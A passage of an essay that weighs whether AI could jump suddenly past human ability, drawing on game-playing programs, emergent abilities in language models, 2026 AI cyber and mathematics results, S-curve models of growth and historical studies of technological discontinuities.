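The comparison is also about feedback, so it mostly concerns self-improvement, which is covered in the section "Whether each improvement makes the next one come faster". Yudkowsky mentions one possibility closer to a jump. An AI that can already improve itself a little might cross the threshold if someone ran it on vastly more computing power, much as the pile went critical when the team added more of the same bricks. He sees almost no way to estimate how likely that is.

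### Crossing the human range in chess and Go

Games allow a more direct test, because ratings and match results show how long machines took to improve from weak human play to the level of the best players. In chess, that improvement took decades.

| Year | Chess program | Approximate rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Mac Hack VI, the first program to enter human tournaments | 1,500 |
| 1983 | Belle, the first to earn a US master's title | 2,250 |
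| 1989 | Deep Thought, which had beaten a grandmaster in a tournament the year before | 2,550 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov | 2,800 (Kasparov's rating) |

The ratings come from slightly different systems, but they imply a gain of about 43 points a year for thirty years, from an ordinary tournament player to the world champion. AI Impacts did find one sizeable jump in chess, in 2007, when the best programs gained a bit over five years' worth of progress at once. But programs had already beaten two world champions by then, so this jump happened above the human range rather than at its edge.

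Computers improved more slowly at Go at first, and much faster at the end. In Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board as a handicap. In 1998 a strong amateur gave one of the best programs 29 stones and still won. In 2008 a program called MoGo beat a professional with a nine-stone handicap, and in 2013 Crazy Stone did so with four. In October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to nil with no handicap. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016, and the top-ranked Ke Jie in May 2017.

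AlphaGo is one of the better examples of a jump in AI. DeepMind gave Crazy Stone an Elo rating of about 1,930 and the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about 3,140, which implies odds of about 1,000 to 1 that AlphaGo would win a game between them. AlphaGo combined a new method, using deep neural networks to guide its search for moves, with far more computing power and money than earlier Go programs. It also passed through the professional range in under two years, while chess programs took fourteen years to get from master to champion.

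Even AlphaGo took more than one step to go from human to far superhuman play. The version that beat Lee Sedol was about 600 Elo points stronger than the one that had beaten Fan Hui five months before, and Lee still won a game. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, was about 1,450 points stronger again and beat the Lee version by 100 games to 0. Progress in Go continued past the human level, but it produced several systems within the human range as well as systems below and above it.

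AI Impacts argues against a threshold at human level because people differ greatly in skill, and how a machine compares with them varies from task to task. There is therefore no single moment when machines start to compete with humans. Chess fits this argument well, but Go fits it less well because the range from a minor professional to the world's best was narrow enough for programs to cross in months.

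### "Emergent" abilities in language models

Language models are much more general than game programs, and for a while they seemed to show many jumps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, which means nobody could predict it by extending the trend from the smaller models. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models could barely do three-digit addition until they reached about 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and then they improved sharply.

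Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often created the jump. Over 92% of the emergent abilities they examined in a large collection of tests appeared under two measures, neither of which gave credit for a nearly right answer. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was, the improvement became smooth.

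A calculation shows why. Suppose a task has several steps, the model gets each one right with the same probability, and a single error spoils the result:

| Success on each step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A small-looking improvement on each step, from 95% to 99.9%, takes the model from almost never finishing the longer task to nearly always finishing it. The jump is still real, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a customer who needs the whole task done has no use for 95 correct steps out of 100. But a developer who measures the individual steps can see the improvement coming.

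Later work suggests that scoring explains only part of these jumps. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text rather than by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until models predicted text well enough, and then rose, even under measures that gave partial credit. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) found a way to predict some of these changes. They gave weaker models extra training on a task, which brought out the ability earlier, and used the results to estimate when models with up to four times as much training compute would acquire it without the extra training. Some thresholds therefore seem to be real, though researchers can predict at least some of them.

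New methods can also change the rate of progress without producing a jump. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

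### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, because of what the company called a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured the ability to exploit known weaknesses, into a single index. Scores had risen in a straight line since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

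Part of the disagreement about Mythos arose because some evaluators had tested an early, intermediate version. That version was very close to GPT-5.5, while the one Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger. Several of the tests were also too easy to show a difference between Mythos and GPT-5.5.

The evidence of a jump in the ability to find weaknesses is poorer. The number of serious weaknesses recorded at 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same weaknesses with that much funding. When Mythos Preview examined curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, it found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms.

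AI models' cyber abilities had improved considerably before Claude Mythos Preview. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes sophisticated abilities in models throughout 2025 and a notable jump with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. The institute's own report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

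Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Claude Mythos does not break the trend after adjusting for its larger size and the time since earlier models, though he thinks the renewed ability to increase size is itself a kind of break. On his account, the model's gains in ability came mostly from its size rather than from a new insight about intelligence.

A jump worth seven months of progress is small for a discontinuity, given that the 2007 jump in chess was worth more than five years. But if a capability doubles every 4.7 months, it nearly triples in seven. Even so, Mythos Preview's jump is much too small to serve as a model for a transition from human to far superhuman ability.

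### The mathematical proofs of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers that an AI model had produced on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. One proves a substantial part of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Another proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on that conjecture for years and found the proof's central construction completely new and bizarre.

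A year earlier, this would have seemed very far away. In September 2025, Aaronson wrote that AI could help a stuck expert but almost certainly could not write a whole research paper that was correct and good (quoted in Willison, 2025). In January 2026, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*, the mathematician Daniel Litt put AI's ability at about the level of a contest problem.

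Even so, several stages came between January and October:

- In March, AI solved a problem from a collection of unsolved research problems, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports.
- In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about distances between points. Quanta Magazine calls this the first historically significant proof by an AI model. Human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks.
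- Around the start of August, OpenAI's Astra solved ten major problems. A researcher at the company, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, said that it had tried other major problems without success.
- In September, as Kakaes, in *Transformation*, recounts, 10,000 AI agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow with a million-dollar prize.

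Mathematicians could follow these stages as they happened, and many were already using the models. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August. But each stage lasted only a month or two, so a graduate student several years into a thesis may have been little better off than if there had been no stages at all.

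October's progress looked more abrupt than it was because OpenAI published everything on one day, although the paper on the Unique Games Conjecture is dated almost two weeks earlier. But the cost of producing results did fall. The September result took thousands of agents, whereas Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of computing on average and cost, very roughly, $100 to $1,000.

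Like the 100-step task, a proof can fail because of one false step. A model that became steadily more reliable could therefore go from solving almost no major problems to solving hundreds. OpenAI gave the October model about 4,000 problems, and it made publishable progress on roughly 9% of them, so it had not passed a point beyond which every problem was easy.

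## S-curves and sudden jumps in the history of technology

AI's progress in mathematics during 2026 was very fast, but fast progress in a technology usually slows down eventually. The aircraft speed record, for example, rose for about seventy years and then stopped. AI will probably follow an S-curve of some kind too, but the transition to superhuman AI could still be sudden. Many people infer from cases like aircraft that it will be gradual, but an S-curve can be steep enough that a technology passes through the middle of it in days, and some technologies have improved in sudden jumps that don't look like an S-curve at all.

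### The logistic equation

The standard S-curve is the solution of the logistic equation:

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = aX\left(1 - \frac{X}{M}\right)$$

Here *X* is the quantity that grows, such as the number of rabbits in a fenced field. *M* is the ceiling, the number of rabbits the field can feed. The constant *a* is the growth rate when there are so few rabbits that each can eat as much grass as it likes. The bracket is the unfilled fraction of the ceiling. When *X* is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. When the field is half full, the percentage growth rate is half of *a*, and as *X* approaches *M*, growth slows to a stop.

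The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, puts it in words: the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come. The same rule can describe epidemics, rumours and sales of a new product, because each spreads from the people who have it to the people who don't. The solution is

$$X(t) = \frac{M}{1 + e^{-a(t - t_0)}}$$

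where *t*₀ is the time at which *X* reaches half the ceiling.

### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

Suppose the performance of a new technology starts at 1 and doubles every year. The table compares three possible futures that differ only in the ceiling on performance.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 100,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
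| 7 | 128 | 128 | 113 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,014 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,800 | 24,700 | 970 |
| 20 | 1,050,000 | 91,300 | 999 |

After five years, the three curves differ by only about 3%, which is less than the error in most measurements of technology. An engineer with only those five years of data could not tell whether the technology would improve another 30-fold, another 3,000-fold or without limit.

In general, when an S-curve has reached a fraction *p* of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by a factor of

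$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

An exponential curve that matches the early growth of a logistic S-curve is 11% higher than the S-curve at a tenth of the ceiling and twice as high at the halfway point. Modis thinks most people would accept a gap of 15% as clear, which occurs when the S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling. From there, it can grow less than eightfold.

A ceiling on growth can take a very long time to show up in real data. Modis fitted an exponential and an S-curve to the total amount of oil the United States had produced since 1859, and the two fitted about equally well until 1951. Even after the slowdown became obvious, the S-curve was not a reliable guide. Annual US production peaked in 1970 and fell for decades, but then hydraulic fracturing made new deposits worth drilling, and production passed its old peak in 2018.

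World population is a more extreme case. When Modis fits an S-curve to the population between 1900 and 2009, the curve levels off below 10 billion. When he fits one to the last two thousand years, the ceiling is 1.75 trillion. He estimates that the larger figure could be off by up to 75% either way, but even the low end is more than forty times the first ceiling. Modis suggests both curves could be right if another period of growth follows the present one.

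### Chains of S-curves

Many technologies have grown like this, with a new method taking over when the old one slows down. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles per hour. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the airspeed record then rose by an average of 16 miles per hour each year until 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, raised it by about 19 years' worth of progress at once. After that, the record rose by 129 miles per hour each year, but nobody has beaten the one set in 1976. Aircraft seem to have reached a ceiling, at least for now, but rockets had already gone far beyond it. The Soviet R-7 missile, first tested successfully in 1957, travelled at about 11,000 miles per hour.

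Computing is the best-known chain of S-curves. Ray Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) compares 49 calculators and computers by how much computing speed $1,000 would buy. These machines used five technologies in turn: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that engineers switch to another as it approaches its limit, so the chain as a whole keeps accelerating. He accepts that matter and energy set a final limit, but does not expect computing to approach it this century.

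Modis replies that the chain will itself turn out to be a larger S-curve. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. Both totals eventually levelled off. Modis's model also predicts that waves in the middle of the larger curve last longest and achieve most, while later ones are shorter and smaller. He therefore treats ever shorter product lives as a sign of exhaustion. When a generation of products lasts only 41% as long as the longest one did, he estimates that the technology is 80% exhausted.

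Kurzweil draws the opposite conclusion from much the same observation. He thinks the time between major changes of method is halving every decade, and that this shows progress is accelerating. One way to test the two views is to measure how much each generation improves on the one before. If Modis is right, the improvements should shrink as the generations get shorter, while Kurzweil expects them not to shrink. Kurzweil's data on computers give him some support, because speed per dollar rose faster under later technologies than under earlier ones.

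Neither man's forecasts have proved very accurate. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 20 million billion calculations per second by around 2023, but a graphics card at that price fell well short. Modis expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18% of people to a ceiling of 33%, but by 2024 about two-thirds of the world's population was online. He also concluded from the short lives of Windows Vista and Windows 7 that Microsoft's operating systems were at least two-thirds exhausted. Windows 10 then went six years without a successor, longer than any earlier version. Kurzweil overestimated growth and Modis underestimated it, as one would expect if the ceiling is so hard to estimate from early data.

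### What an S-curve leaves open

The logistic equation does not specify the height of the ceiling or the steepness of the climb. Suppose that the human level is at 1% of the ceiling for some measure of AI capability. Getting from there to 99% of the ceiling takes

$$\frac{2\ln 99}{a} \approx \frac{9.2}{a}$$

which is about 13 times as long as capability took to double at the start of the curve.

| Doubling time at the start | Time from 1% to 99% of the ceiling |
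|---|---|
| 5 years | 66 years |
| 1 year | 13 years |
| 1 month | 13 months |
| 1 day | 13 days |

Each row describes an S-curve with the same shape and ceiling, but people could spend a whole career working with moderately superhuman AI in the first row, while such AI would exist for only a few days in the last. The S-curves in the history of technology are therefore good evidence against endless growth, but not against a sharp transition. Arguing against a sharp transition requires evidence that the ceiling is close to the human level or that the climb will be slow.

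Modis argues that the ceiling is usually close by the time anybody worries about a growth process, because the process has no serious effect on society until it reaches about a tenth of its ceiling. In his three examples (oil, transistors and world population), growth began to matter at 7% to 13% of the ceiling, which left at most a fourteenfold increase.

However, Modis chose those starting points in hindsight and admits the choice is subjective. For transistors, he also had to forecast the ceiling, and he expected the number on a processor to grow at most eightfold from its level when he was writing. Intel's largest processor in 2011 had about 2.6 billion transistors, and in 2021 Apple began selling a laptop processor with 57 billion, about 22 times as many. Modis also says the remaining growth would not become alarming, but a fourteenfold increase in the number of researchers working on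 AI would be a very large change.

An S-curve doesn't have to start as an exponential. Ord points out that if the plateau is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, growth could follow a singular curve, such as a hyperbola, for only a short time and still cover most of the distance.

Warships may be a real example of accelerating growth that ends at a limit. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts (2020) found that the size of the Royal Navy's largest ships followed something close to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. In 1858, Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched the *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship about five times as heavy as any before it. Growth then stopped after accelerating for two centuries, and by many measures it took around forty years for anyone to build a larger ship.

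### Looking for jumps

The *Great Eastern* also broke the trend in ship size in a single step. Such a step is a discontinuity, and AI Impacts spent several years looking for others. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the researchers collected around ninety suggestions, some by asking on social media and offering a bounty, and some by searching for images of abrupt graphs. They then looked for measures with usable historical data, such as the weight of cotton that one worker could clean in a day. They completed 38 trends in 21 areas and left around fifty suggestions unfinished.

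The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and was at 600 five years ago, and a new invention takes it to 800. The rise of 200 units equals 100 years of progress, but only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For trends that looked exponential, they made the same calculation with percentage growth. They called a jump substantial if it was at least ten years and large if it was at least a hundred. They also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear break from an established trend rather than a stray point in sparse or noisy data.

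The first appearance of a new kind of thing did not count as a discontinuity by itself, because a measure needed at least two earlier data points to establish a trend. If progress stopped for a century and then caught up with the old trend all at once, that did not count either, although people alive at the time might well have called it a jump.

AI Impacts found 88 substantial discontinuities, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and they came from ten events:

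| Event | What jumped | Size in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
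| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
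| A copper-oxide superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature for superconductivity | 140 |

The researchers found no substantial jump in the trend for US syphilis deaths after penicillin was introduced. Book production grew faster after the invention of the printing press, but they saw no clear jump. The two AI trends they examined, chess ratings and error rates in an image recognition contest, contained no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. The contest's entries included AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that helped start the present AI boom.

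### What the jumps had in common

Four of the ten events involved crossing the Atlantic, which Grace attributes to the range of about 1,600 miles that a plane needed to cross without stopping. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft was about as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909, so if it had been able to cross, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet. Planes improved for sixteen years before they could cross, and by then they were several times faster than any ship.

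The first ballistic missile able to cross the Atlantic was bound to break the speed record for carrying a weapon across it by a huge margin. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so the further it has to travel, the faster it must be going when it starts to coast. Crossing the Atlantic takes roughly 7,000 knots, while the fastest planes that could carry a weapon across in the 1940s flew at about 300. Grace notes that somebody who followed the progress of rockets could have predicted this jump.

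An AI could cross a threshold in a similar way. If a company can use an AI researcher only when it does every part of the job acceptably, steady improvement may have little effect until the AI can do the last part. By then, it might be far better than people at the other parts. AI Impacts considers a version of this argument and replies that new technology rarely has to replace a person all at once, because it can do part of the work while people do the rest. That seems right for most research, which researchers already share with AI systems, but not for transatlantic flight, where a plane has to be able to cross the whole ocean.

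Jumps were also more common in things that people weren't mainly trying to improve. The 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. The six trends that roughly measured how well a product did its job overall had only two discontinuities between them, neither large. The *Great Eastern*, for example, was a jump in ship size, but it never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The first Atlantic cable was a huge advance for short messages, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship could deliver a message of more than about 1,400 words sooner.

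This supports Christiano's view that progress is smoother in whatever people compete to improve, which for AI companies is usefulness. The evidence is thin, though, because it covers only six trends and the researchers had to decide which category each belonged in.

Grace also found that jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in speed, and in 14 of those, a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump in 1987 and by 5.7 after it. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, the first sudden improvement in a technology is a reason to expect more.

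### Nuclear weapons

The largest jump of the ten by far was in explosives. Over roughly a thousand years, chemical explosives went from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power, which is two doublings. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which is another eleven doublings. At five hundred years per doubling, those eleven would have taken more than five thousand years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact figures and gets about seven thousand. The true jump was slightly larger, because the calculation counts the weight of the whole nuclear bomb but only that of the explosive material in conventional ones.

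The main cause seems to be a gap in energy density between chemical and nuclear fuels. Burning hydrogen releases 142 megajoules per kilogram, about the most of any ordinary chemical fuel. Fission can release about 80 million megajoules from a kilogram of uranium. Grace (2015) notes in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* that even the weakest nuclear source on a standard list stores thousands of times as much energy as the best chemical one, with nothing in between. Grace adds that a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so nobody could have started with a weak nuclear bomb and improved it.

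A commenter on that post correctly objects that weak nuclear bombs are possible. The American Davy Crockett weapon had a yield of only about ten tons of TNT, and a badly made bomb can blow itself apart before most of its fuel reacts. But the Davy Crockett warhead weighed about 23 kilograms, so it was still more than 400 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, and far more powerful than the same weight of any chemical explosive.

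*AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) distinguishes this jump in explosive power from the threshold in Fermi's pile. Explosives became thousands of times more powerful because weapons makers switched from chemical to nuclear energy. Chemical explosives also work by chain reactions, so the chain reaction alone doesn't explain the difference. Physicists discovered fission less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if bombs had improved smoothly throughout those years, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate.

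AI could repeat the jump in explosives only if no working system could have abilities within some wide range above the human level. Grace sees no obvious equivalent in AI of the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. In chess and Go, at least, successive programs reached many levels between the best human players and today's machines.

The size of the nuclear jump also depends on the measure. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 per ton in 1920, while an additional atomic bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of equivalent explosive power. Including a share of the Manhattan Project's development costs raises the bomb's figure to $111,000. So nuclear weapons did not at first provide more explosive power for the money, though the comparison leaves out the cost of turning TNT into finished bombs. They became cheaper later, and a 2013 plan implies a cost of about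 $400 per ton.

AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoothest in what people care about most, because they search hard for improvements and find plenty of small ones. The cost of explosives fits that idea, but in August 1945 it mattered much less than the fact that a single plane could destroy a city. A company that tracked only the cost of AI research might similarly miss a jump in what AI could do.

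### How far the base rate carries over to AI

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts treats this figure as an upper limit for technology in general because it had gone looking for jumps.

Nuño Sempere (2020), in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, tried to avoid that bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list not compiled with jumps in mind. He read about each one and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of them big. He then assumed that closer study would confirm a third of the big ones as large and robust, which gives 4 in 50, or roughly 10%. His sample is fairer than AI Impacts', but his method depends much more on one person's impressions. AI Impacts had already studied eight of the same technologies and found large, robust jumps in three, which provides a partial check.

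Sempere estimates that a technology that undergoes such a jump has about a 1% chance of doing so in any given year. For AI, he raised the overall chance of a jump from 10% to 30% and the annual chance from 1% to 2%. He says he made these adjustments by feel, without a principled method. AI Impacts is more sceptical. It has found no convincing reason to put the chance of a large jump in AI above the low rate for all technologies, though it considers the question open.

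A bigger problem with applying these rates to AI is that both AI Impacts and Sempere measure jumps in years of progress, so the same jump looks much larger in a slow field than in a fast one. The nuclear jump equaled thousands of years of progress because explosives had hardly improved since the invention of gunpowder. Algorithmic efficiency in AI has been doubling about every nine months, so a jump of the same size, eleven doublings, would equal only about eight years of progress, too few for AI Impacts to count it as even a moderate discontinuity. To count as large, a jump in algorithmic efficiency would have to be about 133 doublings, or a factor of more than 10<sup>40</sup>.

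A commenter on Sempere's post gives a similar example, in which a government secretly spends a trillion dollars on an AI project when the largest known projects cost $100 million. At the rate training compute was then growing, this ten-thousandfold increase would have equaled slightly less than four years of progress. The absence of hundred-year jumps in AI is therefore almost guaranteed, and it is very weak evidence about whether one system could be far more capable than the last.

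For a fast-moving field, the share of progress that comes from jumps may be a better guide than their annual rate. Large, robust jumps occurred in only about 0.1% of years in the average trend but, according to Grace, accounted for about 14% of progress. If AI is about to make as much progress in a few years as other technologies make in centuries, the annual rate would greatly understate the chance of a jump. The 14% figure is probably too high for an ordinary technology, because it comes from the same sample of suspected jumps.

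The study is also mainly about jumps, but an intelligence explosion can happen without one. If the explosion consists of many small steps, sharp changes in growth rate are more relevant, and Grace found them in well over a third of the trends.

Another commenter on Sempere's post shares Yudkowsky's worry about measures chosen in hindsight, and suggests asking instead how a change looked to the people it affected. European ships improved over centuries, but the Aztecs saw none of the intermediate versions. Sempere replies that he did not seek out smooth measures, and that he counted radar as a discontinuity even though it went through several versions during the Second World War.

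People made every advance in these studies, working at human speed. Sempere acknowledges that his probabilities might apply only while humans do the research.

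## Earlier tools that helped make better tools

Some of the tools behind these advances also helped to make their own successors. Machine tools, computers and compilers have done this for decades or centuries without anything like an intelligence explosion. The largest feedback loop of this kind, between people and ideas, did accelerate for most of human history, but then it stopped accelerating.

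### Machine tools

Until about 1800, craftsmen cut screw threads crudely by hand. The London engineer Henry Maudslay changed this with a lathe, now in a museum collection, that is described in Science Museum Group's *Henry Maudslay's original screw-cutting lathe, c.1800*. As the metal workpiece turns, a long screw called the leadscrew moves the cutting tool along it. Gear wheels fix how far the tool travels on each turn, so the craftsman doesn't need a steady hand to cut a uniform thread.

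Machine tools helped make better machine tools by producing more accurate parts. A good lathe cuts good screws, and a good screw can be the leadscrew of the next lathe. But a lathe also copies its leadscrew's errors, so simply repeating the process would have made each screw slightly worse than the last. Engineers had to invent ways to make parts more accurate than the tools that produced them. For example, a long nut touches hundreds of threads at once, so the errors of individual threads partly cancel.

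According to Linda Hall Library's *Joseph Whitworth* (2020), Maudslay considered flat surfaces the first step towards precision machinery. If a worker rubs three metal plates together in pairs and scrapes away the high spots until all three match one another, they must be flat. Two plates aren't enough, because they could match perfectly with one bulging and the other hollow.

Maudslay kept rebuilding the lathe. Holtzapffel, in *Maudslay's Methods Of Originating Screws*, describes a stronger version with larger gear wheels and another powered by steam. The Henry Ford's *Maudslay Production Lathe, circa 1800* gives that lathe's accuracy as several thousandths of an inch, and Gear Technology's *Henry Maudslay* (2015) credits Maudslay with a micrometer that could measure a ten-thousandth. By the 1850s Joseph Whitworth, who had trained in Maudslay's workshop, had a machine that could detect a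 difference of a millionth of an inch. The best measurements therefore became about a hundred times finer in fifty years, with precision doubling every seven or eight years.

Building another lathe might take months, but a round that included a real improvement could take years, because somebody had to think of it. A 1916 history reproduced by Today in Science History calls the combination of slide rest and leadscrew one of the great inventions and says many people contributed to it. A more accurate lathe did not help any of them think faster. The work also got harder as accuracy improved. A steel bar one foot long grows by nearly 80 millionths of an inch when it warms by one degree Fahrenheit, so accuracy to a millionth of an inch requires controlling the temperature of the room.

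### Computers that help design computers

In 1971 Intel's engineers drew the layout of their first microprocessor, the 4004, largely by hand. It had 2,300 transistors. A modern chip can have tens of billions, too many to draw that way. Engineers now write a description of what the chip should do, and software turns it into a network of logic gates, finds a place for each gate and routes the wires between them. Other programs simulate the chip before a factory makes it. All this software runs on existing chips, so each generation supplies the computing power to design the next.

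A round takes roughly two years, about as long as the number of transistors on a chip has taken to double under Moore's law. Faster computers shorten only some of the work. A silicon wafer spends around three months in the factory, and a new factory takes years to build. People still decide what kind of chip to make, track down design errors that the software cannot explain, and develop the manufacturing process.

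Transistor counts doubled every two years for half a century, which is extraordinary compared with most technologies, but this growth was only exponential. They doubled about as quickly in 2010 as in 1975, even though engineers' computers had become many thousands of times more powerful. Engineers used much of the extra power to handle the complexity of the new chips.

### Compilers that compile themselves

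A compiler is a program that translates other programs from a language people can read into instructions for a processor. If it is written in the language it translates, it can translate itself. Tim Hart and Mike Levin did this at MIT in 1962 with a compiler they had written in the programming language Lisp, for Lisp. Of the loops in this section, this one looks most like an AI rewriting its own code, and each round takes only minutes or hours.

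Suppose a programmer thinks of a way to make compiled programs run 10% faster and adds it to the compiler's source code. The old compiler translates this code into a new compiler, which produces faster programs but itself runs no faster. The new compiler then translates its own source code, and the resulting compiler also runs 10% faster. Another round produces the same file, bit for bit, because the source code and the rules of translation haven't changed. The developers of GCC, a widely used compiler, check for this when they build a new version.

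The loop stops because a faster compiler produces the same translations sooner, so a programmer has to make the next improvement. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting estimated that decades of compiler research had doubled the speed of programs only about every 18 years, or 4% a year. A loop can therefore be extremely quick and still achieve very little if each round improves something other than what produces the improvements.

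### Engelbart's plan

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, proposed computer tools that would make people better at difficult intellectual work. He wanted to give them first to the people developing such tools, so that each advance would speed up the next, a strategy he called bootstrapping. He later argued that organisations put some effort into improving their work but neglected to improve how they made those improvements.

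The staff of Engelbart's laboratory used their own system to write, program and plan. In December 1968 they gave a public demonstration of the mouse, linked documents and shared editing over a video link, decades before most people had any of them. The tools eventually spread around the world, but the laboratory's progress did not keep accelerating. Its funding shrank, many of the staff left, and the institute sold the system in the late 1970s. Money was clearly part of the problem, but the staff also still had to come up with ideas themselves, even with better ways to write and file them.

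### More people, more ideas

Population growth is a loop that does supply more inventors. More people have more ideas, and better technology can feed more people. In 1960 three members of the electrical engineering staff at the University of Illinois took this growth to its mathematical conclusion. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Animal populations usually grow more slowly as they become crowded, but the three engineers suggested that people could cooperate against nature because they can communicate, so that a larger population might grow faster. They fitted this curve:

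$$N = \frac{179\ \text{billion}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

Here *N* is the number of people and *t* is the date in years. The curve is almost exactly a hyperbola, and each doubling takes about half the time that remains until 2026.87. The population in the formula becomes infinite on that date, Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve typically differed from the population estimates by only about 7%, and the margin of error on the date was five and a half years. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that, since technology had always kept up with population, people's great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

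The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, showed how such a curve could arise. In Kremer's model, output depends on technology *A*, population *p* and a fixed amount of land. Income per person is

$$y = A\,p^{\alpha - 1}$$

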